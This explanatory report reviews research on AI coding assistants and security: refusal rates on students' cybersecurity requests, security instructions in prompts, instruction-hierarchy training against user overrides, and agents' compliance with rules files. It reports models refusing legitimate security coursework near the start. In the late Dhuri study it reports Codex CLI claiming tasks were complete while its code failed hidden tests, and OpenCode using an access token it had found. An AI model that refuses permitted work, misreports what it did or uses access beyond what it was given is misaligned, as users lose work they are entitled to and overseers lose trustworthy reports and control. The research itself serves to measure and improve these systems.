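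The models failed to help in 12.2% of conversations. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. It reached 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, but the models refused no requests about log files. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for other requests.

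Students who said they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition, were refused more often than the rest (21.8% compared with 11.6%). They may have mentioned permission mainly when a request looked risky, which would also explain the difference. To test this, the researchers reworded the refused requests without the statement of permission, and the first group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This supports their view that the statement itself made refusals more likely, possibly because attackers often make the same claim. However, some of the fall could have come simply from trying again, since models do not always answer the same request in the same way.

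These comparisons use small samples. The published rates imply that only about 130 conversations included a statement of permission. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a statement of permission and attack vocabulary, comes from about ten conversations. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current products.

The study's users were students, but none of its eight task categories was writing deliberately vulnerable code. The refusals reproduced in *MOSAIC-Bench* are closer to an instructor's situation, since a contributor to Juice Shop might well ask an agent to add a vulnerability on purpose. They do not show how often teachers encounter such refusals.

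A provider can decide in advance who gets access instead of judging the claim during the conversation. The Next Web reports that one tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards on cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends this tier for defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's constitution lets an operator instruct Claude to trust what users say about their occupation, which a university could reasonably do for its staff.

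Access of this kind depends on who the user is or where they work, so it doesn't show what a particular query is for. An employee who wants to plant a flaw may have a valid account.

### Strict rules and discretion

The best argument for a strict rule is that people can check whether it was followed. If a project bans disabling certificate checks, a reviewer who finds one disabled can identify the violation without knowing the reason for it, and the model does not have to judge anyone's motives. Anthropic similarly says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

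Anthropic nevertheless prefers judgement in most situations, because rules don't anticipate every case and can do harm when applied where they serve no purpose, as in the WebGoat lesson. The company also currently believes that training a model on a narrow, unexplained rule can affect its behaviour more broadly, for example by teaching it to protect itself at the user's expense. This concern applies more to rules used in training than to a line in a project's rules file.

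Discretion makes a model harder to audit. If it may write a query built by joining strings for an instructor but withhold it from someone else, a reviewer who sees only the code cannot tell whether the model decided correctly. Anthropic says clear rules make the most sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgement is unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Such a query doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions in a classroom exercise, but it meets at least the first in a payment system.

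Because of this difference, strict rules work better within a project, and discretion works better across a provider's whole user base. Secure Code Warrior's example applies only "in this project". A payment company can ban queries built by joining strings in its own code and lose little, because nobody there is writing lessons on injection. If it also maintains a training application, that project can have its own rules file without the ban. For the sortable list, the company can require a written justification that a reviewer can check, as OpenSSF does for `unsafe` blocks. A provider has no such boundary, since the payment company and the instructor may be using the same model.

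## Do security instructions in the prompt make code safer?

Suppose a team has chosen a security rule that suits its project, and nobody on the team wants insecure code. A programmer asks the model for a Python function that checks a name and password against the users table. The request doesn't mention security and doesn't conflict with the rule, so written instructions should work here if they work anywhere.

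Security instructions range from vague to precise. "Write secure code" leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. A list of rules is more detailed, but most of the rules ("never write passwords to a log", "check the size of uploaded files") are irrelevant to any given task. An instruction can also name the specific weakness, as in "this function queries a database, so guard against SQL injection". Researchers have tried all three and report gains of about 3 to more than 70 percentage points.

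### A general request and a named weakness

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers tested six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 142 short tasks in each of three languages from the CyberNative collection. Each model did every task with no security instruction, with a general request for secure code, and with guidance on the weaknesses likely to arise in that task.

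The guidance came from a system called BRACE. A separate language model reads the task and predicts a few CWE numbers that might apply. A program discards any that aren't in the CWE catalogue, looks up the official descriptions and remedies for the rest, and adds them to the prompt. The separate model is given only the task, not the weakness the benchmark assigns to it.

The table gives the share of programs that passed as safe, averaged over the six models.

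| Language | No security instruction | General request | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 8.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| Java | 39.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Python | 17.3% | 79.2% | 97.7% |
| All three | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |

The general request accounted for most of the improvement. Naming the weaknesses removed about 70% of the remaining insecure programs and helped in all 18 combinations of model and language, though the gains varied widely. In Python, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 58.5% with the general request to 97.2% with the weaknesses named, while Claude Sonnet 5 had already reached 96.5% and gained only 2 points.

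The starting point is very low partly because some tasks explicitly require an insecure method, so a model that follows them exactly fails. One requires copying a long string into a ten-character space with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. The figures therefore combine requests that don't mention security with explicit requests for insecure code. The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning, which may have made the models more careless than they are in normal use.

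The percentages are also approximate because Xu and colleagues judged the code with a small language model, which they had trained to tell secure from insecure code in the same collection. The model agreed with their hand labels on 83.8% of 142 generated Python programs. Random errors would be unlikely to produce an improvement in all 18 combinations, but a bias towards code with visible safeguards could exaggerate the improvement.

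A second experiment, in the same three languages, tested which part of the guidance mattered. It used four smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

| What the prompt contained | Share that passed as safe |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 17.8% |
| A general request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Official text on randomly chosen weaknesses | 44.2% |
| Names of predicted weaknesses | 88.0% |
| Names, descriptions and remedies for predicted weaknesses | 91.2% |

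Security text in the prompt helped little unless it fitted the task. When it did, naming the risks worked nearly as well as describing them in full. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the models already knew the remedies and needed only to be told of the risk. Having a model review and repair its own draft was less effective, at 54.9%. The general request for secure code also helped these small models much less than the commercial ones (16 points compared with 62), perhaps because stronger models are better at working out what "secure" requires.

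### When the code also has to work

CyberNative's figures don't measure whether the programs work as intended. In the `strcpy` task, the version written with guidance copies only as much text as fits, so it would print "This is a" instead of the whole sentence the user wanted. That is surely better than corrupting memory, but a user might still call it a bug.

Xu and colleagues therefore ran two further tests that execute the code. CWEval, which the preference experiment also used, consists of 119 small tasks in five languages. A task counts as solved here if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The figures are averages for six downloadable models. In BaxBench, a model writes the whole server side of a small web application, which is then run and attacked. The researchers tested one model on it, Gemma 4 31B, with one attempt per task.

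| Test | Result | No instruction | General request | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Works | 81.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| CWEval | Works and is secure | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench | Works | 65.9% | 64.6% | 62.0% |
| BaxBench | Works and is secure | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

Both instructions still helped, but the gains were far smaller than on CyberNative. On CWEval, the gains also depended on the model. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, did not improve with the general request but rose from 30% to 43% when the prompt named weaknesses. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, rose from 71% to 87% with the general request alone, and naming weaknesses added less than 2 points.

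Results on BaxBench differed by language, which the averages don't show. In Go, naming weaknesses in the prompt raised the share of applications that worked and were secure from 29% to 49%, and slightly raised the share that worked. In JavaScript, the same guidance raised the share that worked and were secure by 1 point, but cut the share that worked from 60% to 52%.

### Agents in large projects

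Most professional programming means adding to existing software. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called SusVibes from real Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code. For each of its 186 tasks, they found a past commit (a saved set of changes) that repaired a vulnerability, went back to the version before the repair, and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. An agent must then rebuild the feature from a description that leaves out security. The project's own tests check whether the feature works, and tests from the repair check whether the flaw has returned. Five software engineers reviewed the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected other, equally safe solutions.

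The researchers ran four models in three agent programs, and gave every agent a general reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced the most working features, for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Across all 12 combinations of model and program, the share of tasks with working and secure code ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Most working features still had the old flaw despite the reminder, but the results don't show how much it helped because no agent ran without it.

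The researchers then tested Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent with two stronger instructions, each added to the reminder. With the first, the agent received the benchmark's list of weakness types and had to choose the relevant ones before writing any code. The second named the weakness type that the task was known to involve, which a real user could rarely do. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

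| Instruction | Working features, of 186 | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses first | 93 | 27 |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 103 | 28 |

Even the correct answer produced only six more features that were both working and secure, a difference small enough to be chance.

One failure helps explain why naming a weakness in the prompt may not be enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to rebuild the code that restores saved sessions in a library that keeps visitors logged in to a website. Sessions have a maximum age, after which the visitor should have to log in again. The model's code stored the maximum age and read the session's start time but never compared the two, so an old session stayed valid indefinitely. A prompt could name "insufficient session expiration", but the agent would still have to work out which of several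 values in the project to compare, and where.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which predicts weaknesses before any code exists. It can predict only weaknesses that are foreseeable from the task description, but some arise from how the model writes the code.

The models in SusVibes date from 2025, but newer ones still have the problem. Wu and colleagues tested frontier agents on similar tasks without a security reminder, and the best agent wrote working, secure code for only about a quarter of the tasks. It is unknown how much a reminder would have helped.

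### Lists of rules

A team that doesn't want to analyse each task can instead give its assistant a standing list of security rules. Bartlett's comparison, the source of the earlier example in which JSON replaced pickle, tested such a list on 2,717 prompts. Bartlett works for Cisco, which wrote the rules, so this is a developer's test of its own product.

Two agents built on GPT-5 answered every prompt. One had no tools, and the other could look up Project CodeGuard's 22 rules. Bartlett told the second agent only that it had "coding guideline tools", because the word "security" alone might have made it more careful. The static analyser Semgrep then checked all the programs, supplemented by CodeQL where it applied.

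| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Alarms without rules | Alarms with rules | Programs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval (university benchmark) | 121 | 66 | 27 | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval (Meta's benchmark) | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 91.2% → 93.1% |

The total number of alarms fell by 36%, from 415 to 264, and the share of programs with at least one alarm fell from about 10% to about 7.5%. The largest fall came on SecurityEval, which people outside Cisco wrote. This reduces the concern that Cisco designed its own templates to match the rules.

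The test did not include an agent given only a one-line request for secure code. On CyberNative, such a line produced most of the improvement, so GPT-5 might have improved about as much with that line as with the 22 rules. Bartlett also reports no functional tests, and lists the use of a single model and the lack of expert review among the limitations.

According to ITdaily's *Cisco Releases CodeGuard*, Cisco describes the CodeGuard rules as an additional layer that doesn't guarantee secure output or replace review by colleagues. Cisco released the project as open source in October 2025 and later announced that it was donating it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

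Most rules files cover much more than security. Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied the rules that 401 public projects had written for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. They developed categories by reading the rules from 30 projects, then had a language model apply those categories to every line in the rest. The rules covered five themes: project information, conventions, guidelines, instructions about the model's behaviour, and examples.

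This scheme has no separate theme for security. Many lines describe which programming languages and libraries the project uses, what each folder contains, how to name things, or what has changed recently. Some conventions can have a security benefit whether or not the author intended it. For example, a sample rule that Jiang and Nam reproduce to illustrate the format requires a particular library for all data validation in one folder of a project.

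These files averaged 463 lines, and the longest had 11,076. In projects that kept their rules in the recommended folder, fewer than two people on average had ever edited them. The sampled projects adopted the feature early, so habits may have changed since.

A security rule could be less effective in a long prompt. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of CWE entries in the prompt, three to five gave the best results. With 100 entries, the share of safe C++ programs fell below 40%. They suspect that the model overlooks the relevant entry among so many others. The same may not happen in an ordinary rules file, where the other lines cover things like folder names rather than CWE entries. Still, the result favours a short list, or a lookup like the one in Cisco's test, over including every rule a team can think of.

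### A prompt tuned against an analyser

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to write a better standing instruction by automated trial and error. They had a language model write ordinary Python requests based on 25 common CWE types and remove any mention of a vulnerability. They kept the requests that led to code that Semgrep flagged, and set aside 250 of them for the final test.

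On those 250, they first tried instructions that a person might write. The strongest called for secure production code and included information about the weakness under test. Frontier models still wrote code that raised an alarm in 23% of attempts. In 12.7% of attempts, the code both raised an alarm and passed its functional tests, so a user who only tried it out would probably have accepted it.

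The tuning process started from a generic system prompt. It ran the coding model and passed Semgrep's alarms and their line numbers to GPT-5.4, which proposed an improved prompt. It then tested each new prompt, kept the most successful ones and repeated the cycle. The final prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, and about as many programs as before passed their functional tests. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 15.8% of GPT-5.4's working programs raised an alarm with the strongest handwritten instruction, compared with 10.1% with the tuned prompt.

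The tuned prompts also increased the share of programs that worked and triggered no security warnings by up to 13.5% on 203 requests adapted from real coding sessions. Tuning costs about $150 per model, and a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

All these results depend on Semgrep, which was used both to tune the prompts and to score the resulting code. When Lunghi and colleagues checked gains of this kind with a separate oracle, most did not hold up. The tuned prompts may have led the models to write safer code, to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises, or both.

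Two weaknesses, code injection (in which a program runs outside text as if it were code) and missing login checks, did not improve. The narrowly worded rule in the earlier draft couldn't ban a missing login check either, because there was no code to prohibit. Einstein and colleagues suspect that login checks depend on design decisions about the whole application, which a single file can't capture.

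They also combined the prompt with an output check. Whenever Semgrep flagged a problem, they sent the line number back to the model and had it try again. The tuned prompt did better after a few retries than the handwritten ones did after 30. Instructions therefore seem worth writing even where a check will follow, because fewer programs then need repair.

### Why the results disagree

The studies' results differ even when models receive no security instructions. About 90% of GPT-5's programs in Cisco's test raised no alarm, whereas only 22% of programs by newer commercial models counted as safe on CyberNative. The tasks explain some of this gap. CyberNative includes requests for insecure methods, while most of Cisco's prompts were evidently easy for GPT-5, so there were few alarms for the rules to remove. SecureForge and SusVibes instead selected tasks on which a model or a programmer had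 already failed.

The oracles account for more of it. Xu and colleagues tried CodeQL on 800 CyberNative programs, half of them insecure, and it was right about 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. An analyser that misses many weaknesses makes the starting point look safe, and it may also overlook much of what an instruction improves. (The comparison flatters their own oracle, which had learned from the same collection, but CodeQL did no better on the programs that they labelled by hand.)

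Security instructions seem to help less on larger tasks. With Gemma 4 31B, the general request raised the share of working and secure code by 18 points on CWEval's small tasks but by less than 4 on BaxBench's whole applications. Part of that difference comes from CWEval's ten attempts. In SusVibes, where an agent must also find its way around a large project, even telling the agent the name of the weakness added only about 3 points.

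The effect of a model's age is harder to separate from that of other factors. Most of the commercial models that responded well on CyberNative are newer than those in SusVibes, but their tasks were also much easier. CWEval allows a fairer comparison because all six models did the same tasks, and the newer and larger models benefited more from a general request for secure code.

Naming the weakness in the instruction matters most when a general request leaves many weaknesses unfixed, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro in Python. But a person or tool has to identify the right weakness first. BRACE's predictor listed the exact weakness among its first three guesses for 58% of CWEval's tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet chose about seven weakness types for each SusVibes task, although most tasks involved just one, and still missed the right type in a third or more of cases.

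### The cost in working code

An instruction can lower the number of insecure programs without producing more secure ones, simply because fewer programs work. In SusVibes, when the agent chose likely weaknesses first, the number of working but insecure features fell from 84 to 66, but the number that were both working and secure rose by only 5. The total number of working features therefore fell by 13.

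Naming the actual weakness gave a better trade-off, with a gain of 6 in secure code and a loss of 3 in working code. On BaxBench, naming predicted weaknesses reduced the share of applications that worked but were insecure by about 12 percentage points. The share of secure applications rose by 8 points, and the share of working ones fell by 4. In JavaScript alone, nearly the whole reduction was matched by a fall in working applications.

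A payment company might accept such losses, because somebody will notice and fix a login page that fails its tests, while one that works but lets strangers in may go unnoticed for years. But Zhao and colleagues found that the losses included some features that had been both working and secure under the general reminder, and that stopped working when the agent had to choose weaknesses first. They suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. Developers who see their assistant fail more often may also delete the rule and lose its benefit.

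BRACE's guidance seems to do little harm where security is not at stake. On HumanEval, a set of 164 ordinary programming problems, the four smaller models solved 79.9% with the guidance and 79.7% without it, although the smallest model's score dropped by about 5 points. Generating code for CWEval took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long with the guidance as with the general request, even with the predictions already stored.

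## Why can a user's request outweigh a written rule?

Suppose a payment company's system prompt contains the rule "never build SQL by joining strings", and a programmer there types "join the strings, keep it simple". The rule is clear and suits the project, but the model may still write the joined query because of how language models turn text into a reply.

### From two sentences to one reply

The rule and the request reach the model in one block of text, with markers that show where each part begins. The assistant's software splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens together to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

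Suppose the model has written as far as `WHERE name =`. It can continue with a question mark, which is the placeholder in a parameterised query, or with a quotation mark that begins string concatenation. The rule raises the probability of the question mark, while the request raises that of the quotation mark. To use invented figures, the question mark might have a probability of 99% with the rule alone and 60% once the request is added. The rule and the request are both inputs to the calculation, and no step in it executes the rule. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer and may repeat the rule there, but they also produce that reasoning token by token.

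A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, does not respond to requests as an AI model does. The Rust compiler rejects a program that stores text in a variable meant for a number, even if the author adds a comment asking for an exception, because the compiler ignores comments.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, points out that people who write security rules don't get the immediate feedback a programmer gets when code fails to compile. Yan collected security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, the rules files of Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and looked for built-in settings that could enforce them. A language model matched rules to settings, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Between 4% and 16% of the rules had a match, depending on how exact the match had to be. Claude Code's settings can enforce "Do not run rails credentials"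 because they can block a named command. They can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they cover commands and file paths but can't read the content of a commit. Presumably no built-in setting could enforce a ban on joined queries either, for the same reason, so the ban depends on the model unless the team adds its own check.

The joined login query has a similar problem because it mixes the programmer's command with the visitor's input. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that programmers prevent SQL injection by not treating users' input as privileged instructions, whereas language models treated every instruction as fully privileged. A language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query's placeholder, because the markers between the system prompt and the user's message are tokens in the same text. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level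 Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that models have no mechanism for enforcing an order of priority.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, OpenAI responded by teaching models which instructions take priority. Its researchers created artificial conflicts between three levels (the system prompt, the user's message, and the output of tools such as a web search) and trained GPT-3.5 to defer to the higher one. The company later added a level between the system prompt and the user for developers who build products on its models.

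Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this *instruction hierarchy* as a procedure. It starts with every possible reply and works down the levels, applying one step at each:

*replies still allowed = replies allowed so far ∩ replies that satisfy this level*

The symbol ∩ means the replies that belong to both groups. If no reply belongs to both, the procedure skips that level. In the payment company example, the rule removes every reply that contains a query built by joining strings. Some of the remaining replies can satisfy a request to check a name and password, but none can satisfy "join the strings", so the procedure skips that instruction and keeps the rule.

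The definition always gives an answer, but it isn't part of the model, which only learns to approximate it during training. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI paired each high-level instruction with a short script that grades the reply. A second model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the model in training and revised it several times. The model in training then answered the final version repeatedly, and the researchers adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

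After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the system prompt in 95% of conflicts with the user, up from 84%. In conflicts between the system prompt and the developer, the rate stayed at 86%. When human testers adapted their attempts to the model's replies, it resisted 88.2% of them, up from 63.8%, so about one attempt in eight still worked. To keep the model from simply refusing whenever it saw a word such as "password", the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. On a separate test of over-refusal, the model did about as well as before.

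This training uses simple rules, such as "include the word 'kiwi'" or "output valid JSON", because a script has to grade them. No short script can decide whether code is insecure. The trained model improved on tests unlike its training, so some of the benefit may carry over to security rules, but guarding a password, as in those tests, is very different from judging whether a database query is secure.

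When a script can't grade an answer, developers can use a language model as the judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested such judges on answers to conflicting instructions. They tended to prefer the answer that followed the user and broke the system prompt, and on one group of simple conflicts most did significantly worse than random guessing. Training with such a judge could teach a model to put the user's request above the system prompt.

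### How well models keep the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, five times each. The conflicts involved issues such as forbidden words, permitted topics and tool use. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts. They passed 96.6% of comparable tests without a conflict, so the conflict caused most, but not all, of the failures.

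In the table, a "reinforced" rule has added wording, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The two columns on rule wording are based on the same 99 direct requests.

| Model | All conflicts | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Direct request | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
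| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% | 89.6% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 83.1% |

Reinforcing a rule takes little effort and often helps a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. GPT 5.4 followed the reinforced rule in all 495 attempts (99 requests, five times each). Even if those attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

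An indirect request can lead a model to break a rule without mentioning the rule. In one test, the system prompt banned the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples". Similarly, a programmer might ask for "the finished query as one string, so I can log it" without mentioning the security rule this would break. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 handled indirect requests noticeably worse than direct ones, possibly because the model first has to recognise that an ordinary task would break the rule.

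Companies have since released newer models, so these figures may understate what the best ones can do. The tests of user requests also leave out code security. (Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did worse than closed ones, especially when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output.)

Some models do not rank the system prompt first. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by where an instruction appeared. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and small model, usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal calculations which side it would follow, and they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% by changing those calculations directly. They tested this on one model and four conflicts about format and style, but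 the result is consistent with a rule being one influence among several, with a strength that can change.

### A specific request against a general rule

A request usually names a particular function and often a particular method. A general rule covers a whole class of code, so the model has to work out that the request belongs to that class. McCauley and colleagues found that models obeyed a ban on one named tool in 89.5% of conflicts but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. "Never write insecure code" resembles the ban on all tools, while "never join strings into SQL" resembles the ban on one named tool.

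Coding agents are least likely to obey a rule that would stop the task altogether. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents tasks in open-source projects that restrict contributions written by AI. Some of the rules only add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code, while others require the agent to decline the task or leave a step to a human. No agent obeyed the second kind of rule in any run where it had to find the rule itself, partly because the agents rarely opened the policy file. But when the researchers quoted the prohibition word for word, three of the four still never declined, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, declined at most 10% of the time. The same kind of prompting raised disclosure to more than 75% for two agents.

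These rules concern who may contribute, not insecure code, but the pattern suggests that a model will more readily add something to a task than abandon the task, probably because training mostly rewards finished work. For the payment company, the instruction "send every value through a placeholder" may therefore work better than a ban, because the model can follow it and still deliver a login function.

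Wording matters in ordinary rules files too. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones, and giving a reason made no difference. Two other models followed prohibitions less often than positive instructions. A rule such as "never do these things in software that outsiders can reach, except for teaching or testing" combines a prohibition with conditions, so models may follow this wording least even though it fits the cases best.

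Compliance looks no better in real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues (2026) checked coding agents' commits against each project's rules files. Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI's Codex. The checks were lenient, so the true rates are probably lower. However, many of the rules concern matters like commit messages, and the agents worked on different projects.

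### Long lists of rules

A team that wants to cover every weakness may end up with dozens of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow in one reply, such as using a required word or an exact opening. With 80 rules or more, no model produced a reply that satisfied all of them. Moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

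The collapse is less severe than it sounds, because a model can fail this test every time and still obey any one security rule nearly always. A model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in only about 1.7% of replies, and Eliav ran 20 trials per condition. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier studies for checking more rules as they lengthened the list, which mixes the effect of length with the number of chances to fail.

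McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested file length more directly. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agent had to begin every function with a fixed comment. McMillan found no detectable difference in compliance between 25-line and 500-line files, or when a second file contained a contrary instruction. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, although much of the drop came within the first few functions. If the decline were even, an agent that complied in 90% of first functions would comply in about 79% of sixteenth ones. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data.

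The extra lines in McMillan's files were mostly project information, while Eliav's were rules that all applied to the same reply. Competing rules may therefore matter more than length. McMillan's rule is also trivial to apply, whereas a model has to recognise a security problem before it can follow a rule about it.

### When the user owns the rules file

On a programmer's own project, the same person often controls both the rule and the request. Someone who wants a query built by joining strings can delete the line that forbids it, leaving no conflict for the model to resolve. Training the model to follow its instructions more faithfully does not improve security in that case.

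The owner can also add instructions, which can have a strong effect. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) deals with rules files that no longer match a project. Its remedy is a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code. A user adds this sentence to a personal file that applies to every project. According to a summary in Dhuri (2026), *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This instruction has a benign purpose, but a careless one in the same file would also apply to every project.

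Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested how agents respond when the instruction file itself requires insecure code. In one experiment, AGENTS.md required the agent to write passwords into the source code for convenience. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke this rule when nothing else in the project contradicted it. When comments in the code warned against such passwords, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often over the 12 tasks of a session.

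In the reverse case, where the file forbade passwords in the code and the comments contained arguments for convenience, the agents mostly followed the file. The researchers conclude that training had given GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 a preference for security. Agents may therefore follow a security rule, which matches that preference, more reliably than the formatting rules in other tests. However, a direct request from the user may well carry more weight than the code comments used in this test.

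### A rules file put to the test

Dhuri's own experiment used a 278-word rules file about secure code. Among other things, the file allows SQL only with placeholders, forbids passwords in source code and requires slow hashes for stored passwords. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in a research archive before the experiment began.

Four agents worked on small web applications in areas such as payments and access control, each with roughly 60 to 120 lines in its main file. Claude Code worked on all 20 applications and the others on about 12. The agents did the tasks with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs did what the tasks required.

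Automatic checkers looked for eight kinds of bug and raised 31 alarms. Dhuri read the flagged lines without knowing which condition they came from and judged every alarm false. Eight of the alarms were for queries that joined in a fixed list of columns or a sort order but sent all values through placeholders, much like the sortable list that a strict ban on joining strings would forbid. No agent had written a real bug of these kinds under any condition, so the experiment could neither show nor rule out a security benefit from the file.

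The file did affect whether one agent's programs worked:

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The cause was a clash that Dhuri had not planned. One rule required an *idempotency key* for any operation that a caller might retry. This key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. Another rule required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI wrote code that required the key even where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. Codex CLI's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

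The other three agents put the task ahead of the rule. Codex CLI's reading is defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading when in doubt. The same words therefore led agents to opposite decisions. Codex CLI followed the written rule over the request, and as a result it did not deliver working software.

A second part of the study placed forbidden actions within the agents' reach, such as a destructive command or a package that nobody should install. An enforcement gate covered most of these actions. Agents attempted a blocked action in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried once and the gate blocked it. An error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in every run with the rules file and every run with no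 file, so the study doesn't show whether the file alone would have kept agents from succeeding.

Dhuri alone wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, and scored the results. Each combination of agent, application and condition ran once. Codex CLI's 11 mistaken reports come from only four applications, because an error in the first step carried over into later ones, and a better-worded rule might have avoided it. The applications are also tiny. The study is a well-documented example of how one rule can misfire, but it provides little evidence of how often rules do.

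### What a small failure rate adds up to

Imagine a model that obeys its security instructions nearly all the time. In the best average result for such instructions, the one that Xu and colleagues obtained by naming likely weaknesses, 4.6% of programs still failed the safety check. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of independent tasks, then

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

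At a failure rate of 4.6% per task, the chance that all 50 programs are safe is 0.954^50, or about 9.5%. The chance of at least one unsafe program is therefore about 90%, and the expected number of unsafe programs is 2.3. Reducing the chance of at least one to 10% would require a failure rate of about 0.2%.

Failures on real tasks are correlated, since a model that mishandles one file upload will probably mishandle the next. This makes a project with no failures more likely, but it also produces projects with many.

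The 4.6% figure also overstates the risk in everyday work. Researchers choose benchmark tasks because something can go wrong in them, and some of the tasks behind this figure explicitly call for an insecure method. Most everyday requests, such as changing the layout of a page, offer fewer chances to introduce a flaw. If one task in ten carried the benchmark's risk and the rest carried none, the rate would be 0.46%, and the chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks would fall to about 21%. It would reach 90% again after 500 tasks, which a busy team with several agents might complete in a few weeks. Dhuri's result of zero bugs in 168 small programs also suggests a low everyday rate, but it is compatible with a rate of nearly 2%, and the checkers covered only eight kinds of bug.

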